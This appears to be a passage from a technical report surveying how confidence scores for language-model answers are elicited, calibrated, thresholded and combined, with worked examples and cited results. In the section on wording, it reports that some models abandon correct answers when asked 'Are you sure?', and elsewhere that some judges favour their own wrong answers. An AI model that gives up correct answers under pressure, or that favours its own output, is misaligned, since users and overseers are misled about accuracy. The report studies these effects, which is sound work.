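Models asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100 use few of the 101 possible values. Dai and Wang asked six models to answer questions and state their confidence in the same reply, using sets of at least 800 questions each on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. The models used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and the three most common made up 78% to 92% of each model's replies.

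GPT-5.2 gave a score of 95 to 42% of its answers, and 85% of those were correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 to 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were correct, barely more than its overall accuracy of 78%. This is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.79 that Dai and Wang report for Gemini. If two thirds of the answers share the top score and are hardly more accurate than the rest, the AUROC of the pooled answers can't be much above 0.6. Dai and Wang average their figures over three datasets, which may explain part of the gap but probably not all.

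Small models tend to be worse at rating their confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong.

The choice of scale affects how well confidence separates right from wrong answers. Dai and Wang measured this separation relative to the model's performance on the task, with 1 meaning that no information was lost. All seven models in this comparison did better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. GPT-5.2 scored 0.95 instead of 0.92, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.79 instead of 0.74. On a related measure that doesn't adjust for task performance, every model did worst on a scale from 0 to 5, which is a reason to be wary of five-point judges.

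A judge model may also give a number outside the requested range when the scale is unusual. When Dai and Wang asked for a number from 3 to 38, Qwen3-30B gave one clearly outside that range in 21% of its replies. The conversion formula then returns a score below 0 or above 1, so the scorer has to check that the number is in range before using it.

### Overconfidence in current models

Early findings on stated confidence were mixed. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Katherine Tian and colleagues' *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that models trained on human feedback could state confidence that was better calibrated than their token probabilities. The stated confidence was still too high. Xiong and colleagues' *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024) also found frequent overconfidence, but according to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, calibration tended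 to be better in more capable models.

Their own results for 15 more recent models are similar, with exceptions. They wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact words of well-known books and facts the models could not know. Each model answered every question three times and stated a probability from 0 to 100. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 0.103, but five models did worse than random guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than older Google models, and nearly all the probabilities it stated were either close to 25 or above 80.

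Claude Opus 4.6's scores covered the whole scale and were underconfident on all four question types, so neither clustering nor overconfidence is universal. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so these rankings don't measure calibration alone.

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested models that were actually judging. Their 14 judges each compared 350 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair correct and the other subtly wrong. The judge chose one and stated its confidence in the choice. Five of the judges show the range:

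| Judge | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 0.12 |
| o3-mini | 74% | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.39 |

The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were among the best-calibrated judges. Part of their advantage may be higher accuracy, since a judge that always claims to be 90% sure has a smaller calibration error if it is right more often. GPT-4o was no more accurate than a coin toss but mostly reported confidence above 90%. Other ways of measuring its confidence didn't help. Its ECE was 0.47 when Tian and colleagues used agreement among ten verdicts and 0.45 when they used token probabilities.

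Reasoning doesn't reliably prevent overconfidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compared the stated confidence of two reasoning models with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict correctness from a model's internal state. Stated confidence was systematically too high and separated right from wrong answers less well than the probe did. More reasoning by the same model doesn't always help. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was 0.121 at high effort.

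An overconfident stated score may still contain useful information. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) looked at questions that a model answered wrongly in every sample. Agreement among the samples could not distinguish these wrong answers from correct ones, but stated confidence and two other measures could, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.89. Stated scores may therefore complement agreement scores.

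### Changes in wording

Changing the prompt can change the score for the same answer. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* compared confidence reported in three formats, one of them an integer from 0 to 100. The researchers decided in advance that a correlation of at least 0.60 between formats would indicate a stable underlying quantity. The correlation for every pair was well below this, and one was −0.07. Two operators who use different formats may therefore rank the same answers in unrelated orders.

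Dai and Wang found GPT-5.2 much less sensitive to changes in the prompt. Asking it to act as a well-calibrated forecaster made almost no difference, and reversing the labels at the ends of the scale reduced performance only slightly. Their results may differ because they changed the prompt around a numerical scale but not the type of reply.

A follow-up question in the same conversation can change the answer itself. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions, then challenged each answer in two separate ways.

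| Model | Correct at first | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 abandoned 72 correct answers and corrected only six wrong ones. Such questions apparently hint that the answer is wrong, so they are poor prompts for a confidence score. Bouchard and Chauhan's self-judge avoids some of this pressure by using neutral wording and leaving out the earlier conversation.

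In a third version, Saadat and Nemzer asked for a confidence between 1 and 100, which they added to a model's total if the answer was right and subtracted if it was wrong. This total doesn't measure calibration, because a model maximizes its expected total by saying 100 whenever its answer is more likely right than wrong. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest total, 13,795, which they interpret as good calibration, but with 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones, it would have scored 13,800 by saying 100 every time. GPT-5.2's total of 8,543 is more informative because it exceeds the 6,600 that the model would have scored by always saying 100. This is possible only if its confidence was lower on average when it was wrong.

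### Leniency towards a model's own answers

A model that judges its own answers may accept its own mistakes. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first or second position. The tasks had verifiable answers, so the researchers could tell when a judge's preference for its own answer was justified and when it was harmful.

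Most of the models' preference for their own answers was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer on a mathematics test and exactly one of the two answers was right, its own was right 97% of the time. Models that were better at a task were generally also better at judging it. But when Qwen2.5-72B's answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on a general-knowledge test. More accurate models gave fewer wrong answers, but when they did give one, they tended to make this error more often.

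A model that has solved a problem incorrectly may make the same mistake when it judges, and would then reject a correct answer from anyone, so these figures don't prove that the models favour their own writing. Either way, a self-judge is least useful on the wrong answers it needs to catch. An external judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. The figures come from comparisons between pairs of answers, and a judge that sees one answer at a time may be more or less lenient.

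Chen and colleagues found that the harmful preference fell substantially when judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and fell most with long reasoning. But reasoning may not reduce every bias. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that stronger reasoning models showed larger judging biases. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong tendency for its judges to be more lenient with models from their own family. Those judges rated the safety of replies, so this is only indirect evidence about factual answers.

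### The judge's own uncertainty

A judge's confidence in its verdict is different from its confidence in the answer. If $c$ is the probability that a correct-or-incorrect verdict is right, the score of the answer is

$$s = \begin{cases} c & \text{if the verdict is "Correct"} \\ 1-c & \text{if the verdict is "Incorrect"} \end{cases}$$

If a judge model marks an answer wrong with 90% confidence, the answer's score should be 0.1. Software that saves only the 90% would give the answer a high score instead.

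*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of estimating $c$: the model's stated confidence from 1 to 10, five votes by the model, and the token probability of "yes" or "no". Seven open-weight models decided whether students' science answers met a point in a marking rubric. Because they had the rubric, the models were graders in this report's terminology, but the same estimates are available for a judge.

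Stated confidence had the lowest average ECE, at 0.166, compared with 0.229 for the five votes and 0.235 for token probabilities. None of the three separated right from wrong verdicts well, with average AUROCs for each dataset and model size between 0.54 and 0.66.

The votes also show why repeatability is weak evidence that a verdict is right. All five votes agreed in 89.5% of cases, and the average agreement was about 0.97, but the majority verdicts were right only 69% to 78% of the time, depending on the dataset and the size of the models. In *CAREBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the least repeatable of the three judges and also agreed least with human annotators.

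Other methods use more than the judge's written reply. *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge* compares the assessments a judge generates with the possible ratings, builds a matrix of token probabilities, and labels the judge's uncertainty as high or low. Despite its name, the method needs token probabilities. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trains a probe on a reasoning judge's internal state, which avoids repeated verdicts but requires access to the model. Both the probe and any calibrator need graded answers. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines whether a calibrator fitted in one domain works in another.

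### Verdict probabilities and panels as a remedy

Judge scores are coarse when they come from a single written verdict. The probabilities the judge assigns to each possible verdict give a much finer scale, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that the mean verdict, weighted by these probabilities, consistently outperformed the most likely one. The advantage shrank when the judge reasoned first, because its probabilities then tended to concentrate on one verdict, making the two scores nearly the same. Results were often better without the reasoning. An operator may therefore have to choose between a judge that reasons and one whose verdict probabilities are informative. If an interface returns no token probabilities for a reasoning model, the operator has only the written verdict.

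A panel also produces finer scores than a single judge. If each judge can give three verdicts, the mean of $J$ judges has $2J+1$ possible values, or seven for three judges. Bouchard and Chauhan cite a 2024 experiment by Verga and colleagues in which a panel of smaller models outperformed a single large judge.

Averaging cancels errors only if the judges make different ones. If every pair of judges has the same correlation $\rho$ between its errors, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

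$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.4, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families, classifying how pairs of sentences relate, provided as much information as about 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. On one dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On another, the best member was more accurate than the panel. If most judges have learned the same false claim that Chicago hosted the 1904 Olympics, adding more of them will raise the wrong answer's score.

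Weighting judges unequally can help a little. In *CAREBench*, the weighted panel agreed with human annotators at a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.55, compared with 0.50 for equal weights. Tian and colleagues have another model make the final decision after reading the judges' verdicts and explanations. They report better accuracy and calibration than with voting, but the final model could still share the panel's mistakes.

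## From a bounded score to a probability of being correct

The Olympics answer now has scores from all three families, and every one of them lies between 0 and 1.

| Scorer | Score of "It was Chicago." |
|---|---|
| First judge, "I am not sure" | 0.50 |
| Joint token probability | 0.55 |
| Exact match rate | 0.60 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy score | 0.75 |
| Non-contradiction probability | 0.80 |
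| Second judge, 85 out of 100 | 0.85 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.86 |
| Rescaled cosine | 0.96 |

The answer is wrong, but one error doesn't show that the 0.96 score is unreliable. About four in every hundred answers that a calibrated scorer rates at 0.96 should be wrong, and this could be one of them. Measuring how often answers with a given score are correct requires many graded answers.

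Real scores differ even more. When GPT-4o answered 48 to a mathematics problem whose answer was 42, the average token-probability score of its samples was 0.996 and P(True) was 0.18. CVS Health found that the threshold with the best F1-score on 50 graded answers was 0.64 for the token-probability average and 0.02 for P(True), so the same number means different things on the two scales.

### Scaling without graded answers

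Range normalisation uses only the scores themselves. Three common scalers take their constants from a reference set of earlier scores:

$$\text{min-max: } \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}} \qquad \text{z-score with sigmoid: } \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-\mu)/\sigma}} \qquad \text{percentile: share of reference scores} \le x$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reference scores. Applied to answers A to F from the earlier example, with the same six scores as the reference set, they give:

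| Answer | Raw score | Min-max | Z-score with sigmoid | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| E | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| F | 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

These numbers would be the same if all six answers were wrong. The z-score method always maps the average score to 0.5. Gemini 1.0 Pro was far more accurate on SVAMP than on NQ-Open, but a typical answer would score about 0.5 on both if the mean and standard deviation were computed separately for each dataset. An answer needs a raw score 2.9 standard deviations above the mean to reach 0.95, which may be impossible if most scores lie near the maximum.

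Min-max scaling depends on the lowest and highest reference scores, so one outlier can compress all the others into a narrow range. Amit and colleagues therefore use the 1st and 99th percentiles as the limits and set scores beyond them to 0 or 1, which creates a few ties.

### Platt scaling

A calibrator needs graded answers. The simplest widely used one is Platt scaling, a logistic regression with the raw score $s$ as its only input. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, write it in essentially this form:

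$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(ws+\beta)}}$$

Fitting means choosing $w$ and $\beta$ to minimise the log loss, which is large when an answer gets a high probability and turns out wrong, or a low one and turns out right:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[o_i\log\hat{p}(s_i) + (1-o_i)\log(1-\hat{p}(s_i))\big]$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $\beta$ is zero, so $\sum_i \hat{p}(s_i) = \sum_i o_i$. The average calibrated score therefore equals the accuracy on the graded answers. This corrects overall overconfidence even if the curve has the wrong shape.

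For the six answers, $w$ is about 9.6 and $\beta$ is about −5.93. A raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.94, and 0.3 becomes 0.05. Any positive $w$ gives a strictly increasing function, so AUROC stays at 0.89. If wrong answers tend to score higher than correct ones, $w$ is negative and the calibrator reverses the ranking.

The curve has only two parameters, which limits the shapes it can take. Token-probability scores often fall between 0.98 and 1, and with a $w$ of 9.6 the calibrated probability can differ by at most about 5 percentage points across that range. Using the log-odds $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$ in place of $s$ maps 0.98 to 3.9 and 0.9999 to 9.2, so the curve can give them more distinct probabilities.

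### Isotonic regression and binning

Isotonic regression drops the assumption of a particular curve. It looks for the values closest to the outcomes, by squared error, that never fall as the raw score rises. The usual algorithm sorts the answers by score and pools neighbours that are in the wrong order. From F up to A, the outcomes are

$$0,\ 0,\ 1,\ 0,\ 1,\ 1$$

The only fall is from D (correct, 0.6) to C (wrong, 0.7). Pooling the two gives each their average of 0.5, and the resulting sequence, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, never falls. In larger sets, a pooled group may still be higher than the next one, so the algorithm keeps merging until no fall remains.

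Histogram binning divides the range of scores into intervals and replaces each score with the accuracy of the answers in that interval. With two bins split at 0.5, answers A to D all get 0.75, and E and F get 0.

| Answer | Outcome | Raw | Platt | Isotonic | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.75 |
| C | 0 | 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
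| D | 1 | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| E | 0 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Isotonic regression appears to improve the ranking, but only because it pooled the one misordered pair in the data used to fit it. On new answers, the ties it creates may harm the ranking more than they help. It also gives A and B a probability of 1 based on just two answers. Binning with many narrow bins can reverse the order of scores, because a higher bin can by chance have a lower accuracy than the one below it.

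The LM-Polygraph library uses bins to turn an unbounded uncertainty value into a confidence score in one step, an approach called performance-calibrated confidence. *LM-Polygraph* (2023) describes earlier attempts with quantiles and with division by the largest value in a validation set. The binned version takes the average quality of the validation answers whose uncertainty falls in the same bin:

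$$C(x) = \frac{1}{|b(x)|}\sum_{i \in b(x)} q_i$$

where $b(x)$ is the bin and $q_i$ the quality of answer $i$. If $q_i$ is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, this is histogram binning. The library's demonstration used ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap of an answer with a reference text. A confidence of 0.6 then predicts an average overlap of 0.6, which isn't a 60% chance of being correct.

### Calibrating a judge's verdicts

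A judge that can only reply "Incorrect", "I am not sure" or "Correct" doesn't need a curve. Calibrating it means estimating three accuracies. Suppose a grader has marked 1,000 answers that the judge has also assessed:

| Verdict | Assumed score | Answers | Correct | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 0 | 200 | 50 | 0.25 |
| I am not sure | 0.5 | 100 | 30 | 0.30 |
| Correct | 1 | 700 | 560 | 0.80 |

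The gap between 0.25 and 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.055, so 1,000 answers aren't enough to show that answers judged "I am not sure" are correct more often than those judged "Incorrect". Platt scaling would suit this judge badly because it places the log-odds of the middle verdict exactly halfway between the other two. A curve through 0.25 and 0.80 would therefore put "I am not sure" at 0.54 rather than 0.30.

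Even an answer judged "Incorrect" can have a probability of being correct well above 0. In CVS Health's *Tunable Ensemble for LLM Uncertainty (Advanced)*, GPT-4o-mini solved arithmetic word problems and then judged its own answers. All ten answers displayed in the demonstration are correct, but the model gave four of them a score of 0. For one of those four, every resample agreed with the original answer and the token-probability score was 0.9999.

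Bouchard and colleagues also offer judges that give a two-way verdict, a five-point rating or a continuous score. Converting the five-point rating to a probability requires five accuracies, one for each rating, and those for the rarest ratings will take longest to estimate. Converting the continuous score requires one of the calibrators above.

### Gemini 2.5 Flash on NQ-Open

CVS Health's *Confidence Score Calibration Demo* shows the effect of calibrating a real score, the length-normalised token probability. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 1,500 NQ-Open questions, with an instruction to give only the answer. CVS Health fitted isotonic regression on 1,000 answers and tested it on the other 500, of which 48% were correct. The last column adds the base-rate scorer for comparison.

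| | Raw score | Calibrated score | 0.48 for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.905 | 0.493 | 0.480 |
| ECE | 0.428 | 0.031 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.421 | 0.233 | 0.250 |
| Log loss | 2.587 | 0.793 | 0.692 |

The raw score overstated the probability of being correct by 42 percentage points on average. Calibration removed almost all of this error, leaving an ECE of 0.031. That is about as low as this test could measure, because even a perfectly calibrated score would have an ECE of about 0.03 by chance with 500 answers spread evenly over three bins.

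The Brier score fell by almost half, but it ended only 0.017 below the score for assigning 0.48 to every answer. Murphy's decomposition shows why by separating reliability error from resolution. The square of the ECE, a lower bound on reliability error, fell from 0.183 for the raw score to 0.001 for the calibrated one, so almost all of the 0.188 fall in the Brier score came from better reliability. The calibrated score's resolution is roughly 0.018, while a perfect scorer's would be 0.250, equal to the uncertainty term at an accuracy of 0.48. Its square root is about 0.13, so the accuracy of a typical group of answers was only about 13 points above or below the average. These figures are approximate because scores within a bin differ.

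The calibrated score had a worse log loss than the constant, probably because isotonic regression can give probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, as it did for four of the six answers above. When such a prediction is wrong, its log loss is infinite in principle and very large in software that caps it. A couple of such errors among 500 answers could account for the difference. The largest gap in any bin also barely changed, from 0.511 to 0.500.

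This demonstration for a software library uses one model, one dataset and one split of the questions. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, graded the answers against the key, so any grading errors affected both the calibrator and the test. The printed examples also conflict. Isotonic regression can never give a higher raw score a lower value, yet a raw score of 0.989 becomes 0.634 in the training rows and 0.997 becomes 0.538 in the test rows. Each set of rows is consistent within itself, so CVS Health probably refitted the calibrator between printing the two. The test results may come from a different fit than the one the training rows show.

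### Scalers and binning on SALT

Amit and colleagues compared scalers with a calibrator in a much larger study. Their benchmark, SALT (Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target), generates tasks with one possible correct output, such as multiplying matrices, tracing what a Python function returns or writing the complement of a DNA sequence. A program can therefore mark every part of a long output by exact comparison, which avoids labelling errors by models or people. The main results cover six tasks, with more than 50,000 parts in total, and over 50 models. The scores apply to single items, such as one entry of a matrix, or to lines, such as one row, so they aren't quite confidence scores for whole answers.

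Amit and colleagues compared methods including the z-score with sigmoid, min-max scaling with trimmed limits, and binning with 5, 10 or 100 bins. They call all of these calibration methods, although only binning uses correctness labels. For each combination of model, task and prompt type, they fitted each method on one part of the data and applied it to the rest.

Binning consistently had the lowest ECE, for single items and for lines, but it made AUROC worse. This may be partly because the bins have equal widths between the lowest and highest training scores, including outliers. Suppose nearly all perplexities lie between 1 and 2 but one is 101. Five bins would each be 20 wide, so every item except the outlier would fall in the first and get the same score. ECE would be close to zero and AUROC close to 0.5, as for the base-rate scorer. Bins with equal numbers of answers would avoid this,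 though they would also create ties.

An operator can show the calibrated score as a probability and use the raw score to rank answers. Amit and colleagues do something similar in their analysis, using whichever method works best for each metric. The ECE and AUROC they report for a model may therefore come from two differently scaled scores, and shouldn't be read as the performance of a single score.

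### How many graded answers are enough

An accuracy estimated from graded answers has sampling error, as does an agreement share estimated from resamples. Estimating an accuracy of 0.8 to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 250 graded answers. Getting that precision in each of ten bins would take about 2,500, if the answers were spread evenly across the bins.

Isotonic regression forms its groups from the data, and they can be small. The calibrated values in CVS Health's demonstration look like simple fractions, such as 0.888889 (8/9) and 0.538462 (7/13). This suggests that some groups contain as few as 9 or 13 of the 1,000 training answers, although 16/18 and 14/26 would give the same values. A value of 8/9 from nine answers has a standard error of about 0.10.

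Platt scaling estimates only two numbers from the whole set, so it needs fewer answers. CVS Health recommends Platt scaling for small datasets and isotonic regression for larger ones, and uses Platt scaling as the default in its *uqlm.calibration.score_calibrator.ScoreCalibrator*. Lin, Liu and colleagues also chose Platt scaling because they had fewer than 2,000 training examples for each of their tasks, which were repairing bugs, fixing security flaws and revising code after a reviewer's comment.

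However, a simple calibrator can't make an uninformative score useful. In earlier work on program repair that Lin, Liu and colleagues cite, Platt scaling gave nearly the same probability to every answer. This happens when the fitted $w$ is close to zero, which again produces the base-rate scorer. Its ECE can look excellent, so Lin, Liu and colleagues ignore ECE and the Brier score in such cases and also count how many of ten bins the calibrated scores occupy. To fix the problem, they propose using a better raw score. In their tests on 14 models, the minimum token probability worked best, probably because a code revision can fail on a single wrong token while the rest is routine.

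### New models, topics and subgroups

A calibrator is fitted to a particular set of answers, so, like a threshold, it may no longer hold if the model, prompt, sampling temperature, number of resamples or mix of questions changes.

One case has an exact correction. Suppose correct answers keep the same distribution of scores as before, and so do wrong ones, but accuracy changes from $a$ to $a'$. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is correct change by a constant factor:

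$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{a'/(1-a')}{a/(1-a)}$$

If accuracy rises from 48% to 80%, the odds of being correct rise by a factor of 4.3, and an answer with a calibrated score of 0.50 has an 81% chance of being correct. A new model will usually also change the score distributions of correct and incorrect answers, which requires refitting the calibration on new graded answers. A small sample can show whether refitting is necessary. With 200 fresh answers, the standard error of the accuracy is at most 3.5 points, so a gap of 10 points between average score and accuracy would be unlikely to be due to chance.

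Calibration can also fail for parts of an unchanged set of questions, as in the earlier example of an easier and a harder half. On yes-or-no questions, for instance, a score can be too low for the "Yes" answers and too high for the "No" answers. MAPIE's *Calibration*, a page of documentation for an open-source Python library, describes a stricter standard for this situation, called top-label calibration:

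$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{score} = q,\ \text{label} = c) = q \quad\text{for every } q \text{ and every label } c$$

Meeting it means fitting a separate calibrator for each label. Free-form answers have no fixed labels, so Lin, Liu and colleagues form groups from the data. They represent each input and output as an embedding, reduce it to 20 dimensions, add the raw score, and group similar cases with a clustering algorithm. They then fit Platt scaling separately to each group. For cases that fit no group, they use either the overall calibrator or the raw score. This worked better than using a single calibrator for all cases, mostly for code revised after review comments and less so for the two repair tasks.

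Separate calibrators for each group can improve the ranking of answers, which a single increasing function cannot do, because group membership is new information. If one topic is much easier than another, answers on the easy topic move up. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, use the same kind of information more directly. They train simple classifiers on existing confidence scores and on whether the model answered similar questions correctly, and report that these classifiers consistently outperform the original scores. They point out that an operator has to test any score on graded answers before using it, so the labels should already exist.

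Every division leaves fewer graded answers per group, and some important divisions are easy to miss. On SALT, for example, the ECE of the average token probability rose from about 0.2 near the start of an output to above 0.5 near the end. Binning reduced the error for most of the output but left it high at the beginning, apparently because a mapping fitted on all positions together didn't suit the first items.

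### Calibration without graded answers

A few methods replace the missing labels with another model's probabilities. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, start from the observation that a model is often better calibrated before post-training than after it. They run the pretrained and the post-trained version on the same multiple-choice questions, then soften the post-trained model's probabilities until they resemble the pretrained model's. If $z$ is the list of the post-trained model's logits (its unnormalised log-probabilities for the options), the new probabilities are

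$$\text{softmax}(z/\tau)$$

The constant $\tau$ rescales the scores like a sampling temperature, but without changing the chosen answer. It is fitted to minimize the average difference between the two models' distributions.

The pretrained and post-trained models typically choose different answers on 29% of questions in MedMCQA, a medical exam set, and 47% in MathQA, a set of mathematics problems. On these questions, matching the pretrained model takes probability away from the post-trained model's answer, which may well be the better one, and can make $\tau$ far too high. In the extreme case, the best fit is an infinite $\tau$, which gives every option the same probability. An earlier method, DACA, left these questions out.

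SupportCal keeps questions on which the pretrained and post-trained versions of a model disagree, but gives them less weight. Suppose the pretrained model gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.40 and the post-trained model's answer a probability of 0.30. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.75. Luo and colleagues calculate the same ratio for other pretrained models of similar size and average the results. If the average is 0.70, the question gets 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525 times the weight of a question on which the two versions agree.

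| Average ECE | Uncalibrated | DACA | SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA, 12 models | 0.319 | 0.067 | 0.051 |
| MathQA, 7 models | 0.264 | 0.078 | 0.057 |

Most of the improvement comes from borrowing the pretrained model's calibration, which DACA already did. Even then, calibration can remain poor. On a third dataset, where the task is to classify tweets as positive, negative or neutral, the average ECE was still 0.151 with SupportCal. Luo and colleagues compare only methods that need no labels, so their results don't show how much accuracy an operator would gain by grading a few hundred answers.

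They also report only ECE, although this kind of rescaling can change how questions rank by confidence when there are more than two options. Suppose the probabilities are 0.51, 0.49, 0 and 0 on one question, and 0.67, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.11 on another. With $\tau = 2$, the top probabilities become about 0.505 and 0.45, so the first question now ranks above the second.

SupportCal requires a fixed list of options and the pretrained version of the model, which is rarely available for commercial systems. Luo and colleagues leave free-form answers to future work.

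### Conformal thresholds

An operator who only accepts or rejects answers may not need a probability for each one. Conformal methods use graded answers to set a score threshold that limits errors, and they work with scores on any scale.

To limit the share of wrong answers that get through to $\alpha$, take the scores of $n$ wrong answers, sort them from lowest to highest, and set the threshold $\tau$ (no longer a temperature) at number

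$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 99 wrong answers and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score, and the system accepts a new answer only if it scores higher. If the new answer is wrong and comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and the system accepts it only if it is in the top ten. Its chance of acceptance is therefore at most 10%, averaged over possible sets of graded answers. This depends only on ranks, so first calibrating the score with a strictly increasing function would not change which answers the system accepts.

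Even with this guarantee, more than 10% of accepted answers can be wrong. Suppose a model gets 48% of 1,000 questions right, and the threshold lets through 10% of its wrong answers and 30% of its correct ones. The system then accepts 52 wrong answers and 144 correct ones, so more than a quarter of the answers users see are wrong.

A second rule limits the chance that an answer is both wrong and accepted. The operator lowers the threshold as far as possible while

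$$\frac{\text{wrong answers accepted} + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

where $n$ now counts all graded answers, correct and wrong. With 500 of them and a limit of 5%, the threshold may let through 24 wrong ones. Limiting the error rate among accepted answers alone is harder, because it depends on how many answers the system accepts. If 10 of 200 accepted answers are wrong, the observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 8%, and trying many thresholds on the same answers calls for a further margin.

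These limits hold only if new answers come from the same distribution as the graded ones, so changing the model or topic undermines them, as it does a calibrator. Even when the limits hold, using a weak scorer can mean discarding many correct answers along with the wrong ones.

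## Combining several scores into one

An increasing calibrator can't improve a weak score's ranking of answers, but a second score that carries different information can. Scorers in combination are called an ensemble, and the usual way to combine them is a weighted average. Bouchard and Chauhan write it for $K$ scorers as

$$\hat{s}(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\hat{s}_k(y), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

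If every score lies between 0 and 1, so does their weighted average. With weights of 0.5 for non-contradiction probability, 0.3 for minimum token probability and 0.2 for the first judge, the Olympics answer scores (0.5 × 0.80) + (0.3 × 0.64) + (0.2 × 0.50), or 0.69.

### Fixed weights in BSDetector

Chen and Mueller chose the weights for BSDetector in advance. They first combine two agreement scores and then add the model's assessment of its own answer:

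$$O = 0.8\,\text{NCP} + 0.2\,\text{EMR}, \qquad C = 0.7\,O + 0.3\,S$$

NCP is the non-contradiction probability and EMR is the exact match rate. Chen and Mueller included EMR because NLI models can be unreliable on single-word answers. $S$ averages the model's verdicts on two follow-up questions, the second of which asks whether it is really sure. The overall weights are 0.56 for non-contradiction, 0.14 for exact match and 0.30 for self-assessment. If the model replies "I am not sure" both times, the Olympics answer scores 0.68. Chen and Mueller write that the weight of 0.7 should be increased if one trusts the model's self-assessment more, but it should be decreased, because it multiplies the agreement score in their formula.

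BSDetector also asks for step-by-step reasoning when it draws the resamples, though not for the original answer. The AUROCs for GPT-3.5 Turbo show how much this contributes:

| Dataset | Self-assessment alone | BSDetector without the reasoning prompt | Full BSDetector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.831 | 0.837 | 0.951 |
| SVAMP (mathematics) | 0.839 | 0.882 | 0.927 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.506 | 0.665 | 0.769 |
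| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.655 | 0.792 | 0.817 |

On GSM8K, combining the scores adds almost nothing unless the resamples include reasoning. Reasoning probably makes the resamples more accurate than the original answer, so agreement with them is a better test of whether that answer is correct.

No single set of weights suits every task. When Chen and Mueller replaced their similarity measure with simple word overlap, AUROC rose from 0.769 to 0.857 on CSQA but fell from 0.817 to 0.650 on TriviaQA. Bouchard and Chauhan's library offers BSDetector for operators who have no graded answers and a tunable ensemble for those who have some.

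### CoCoA

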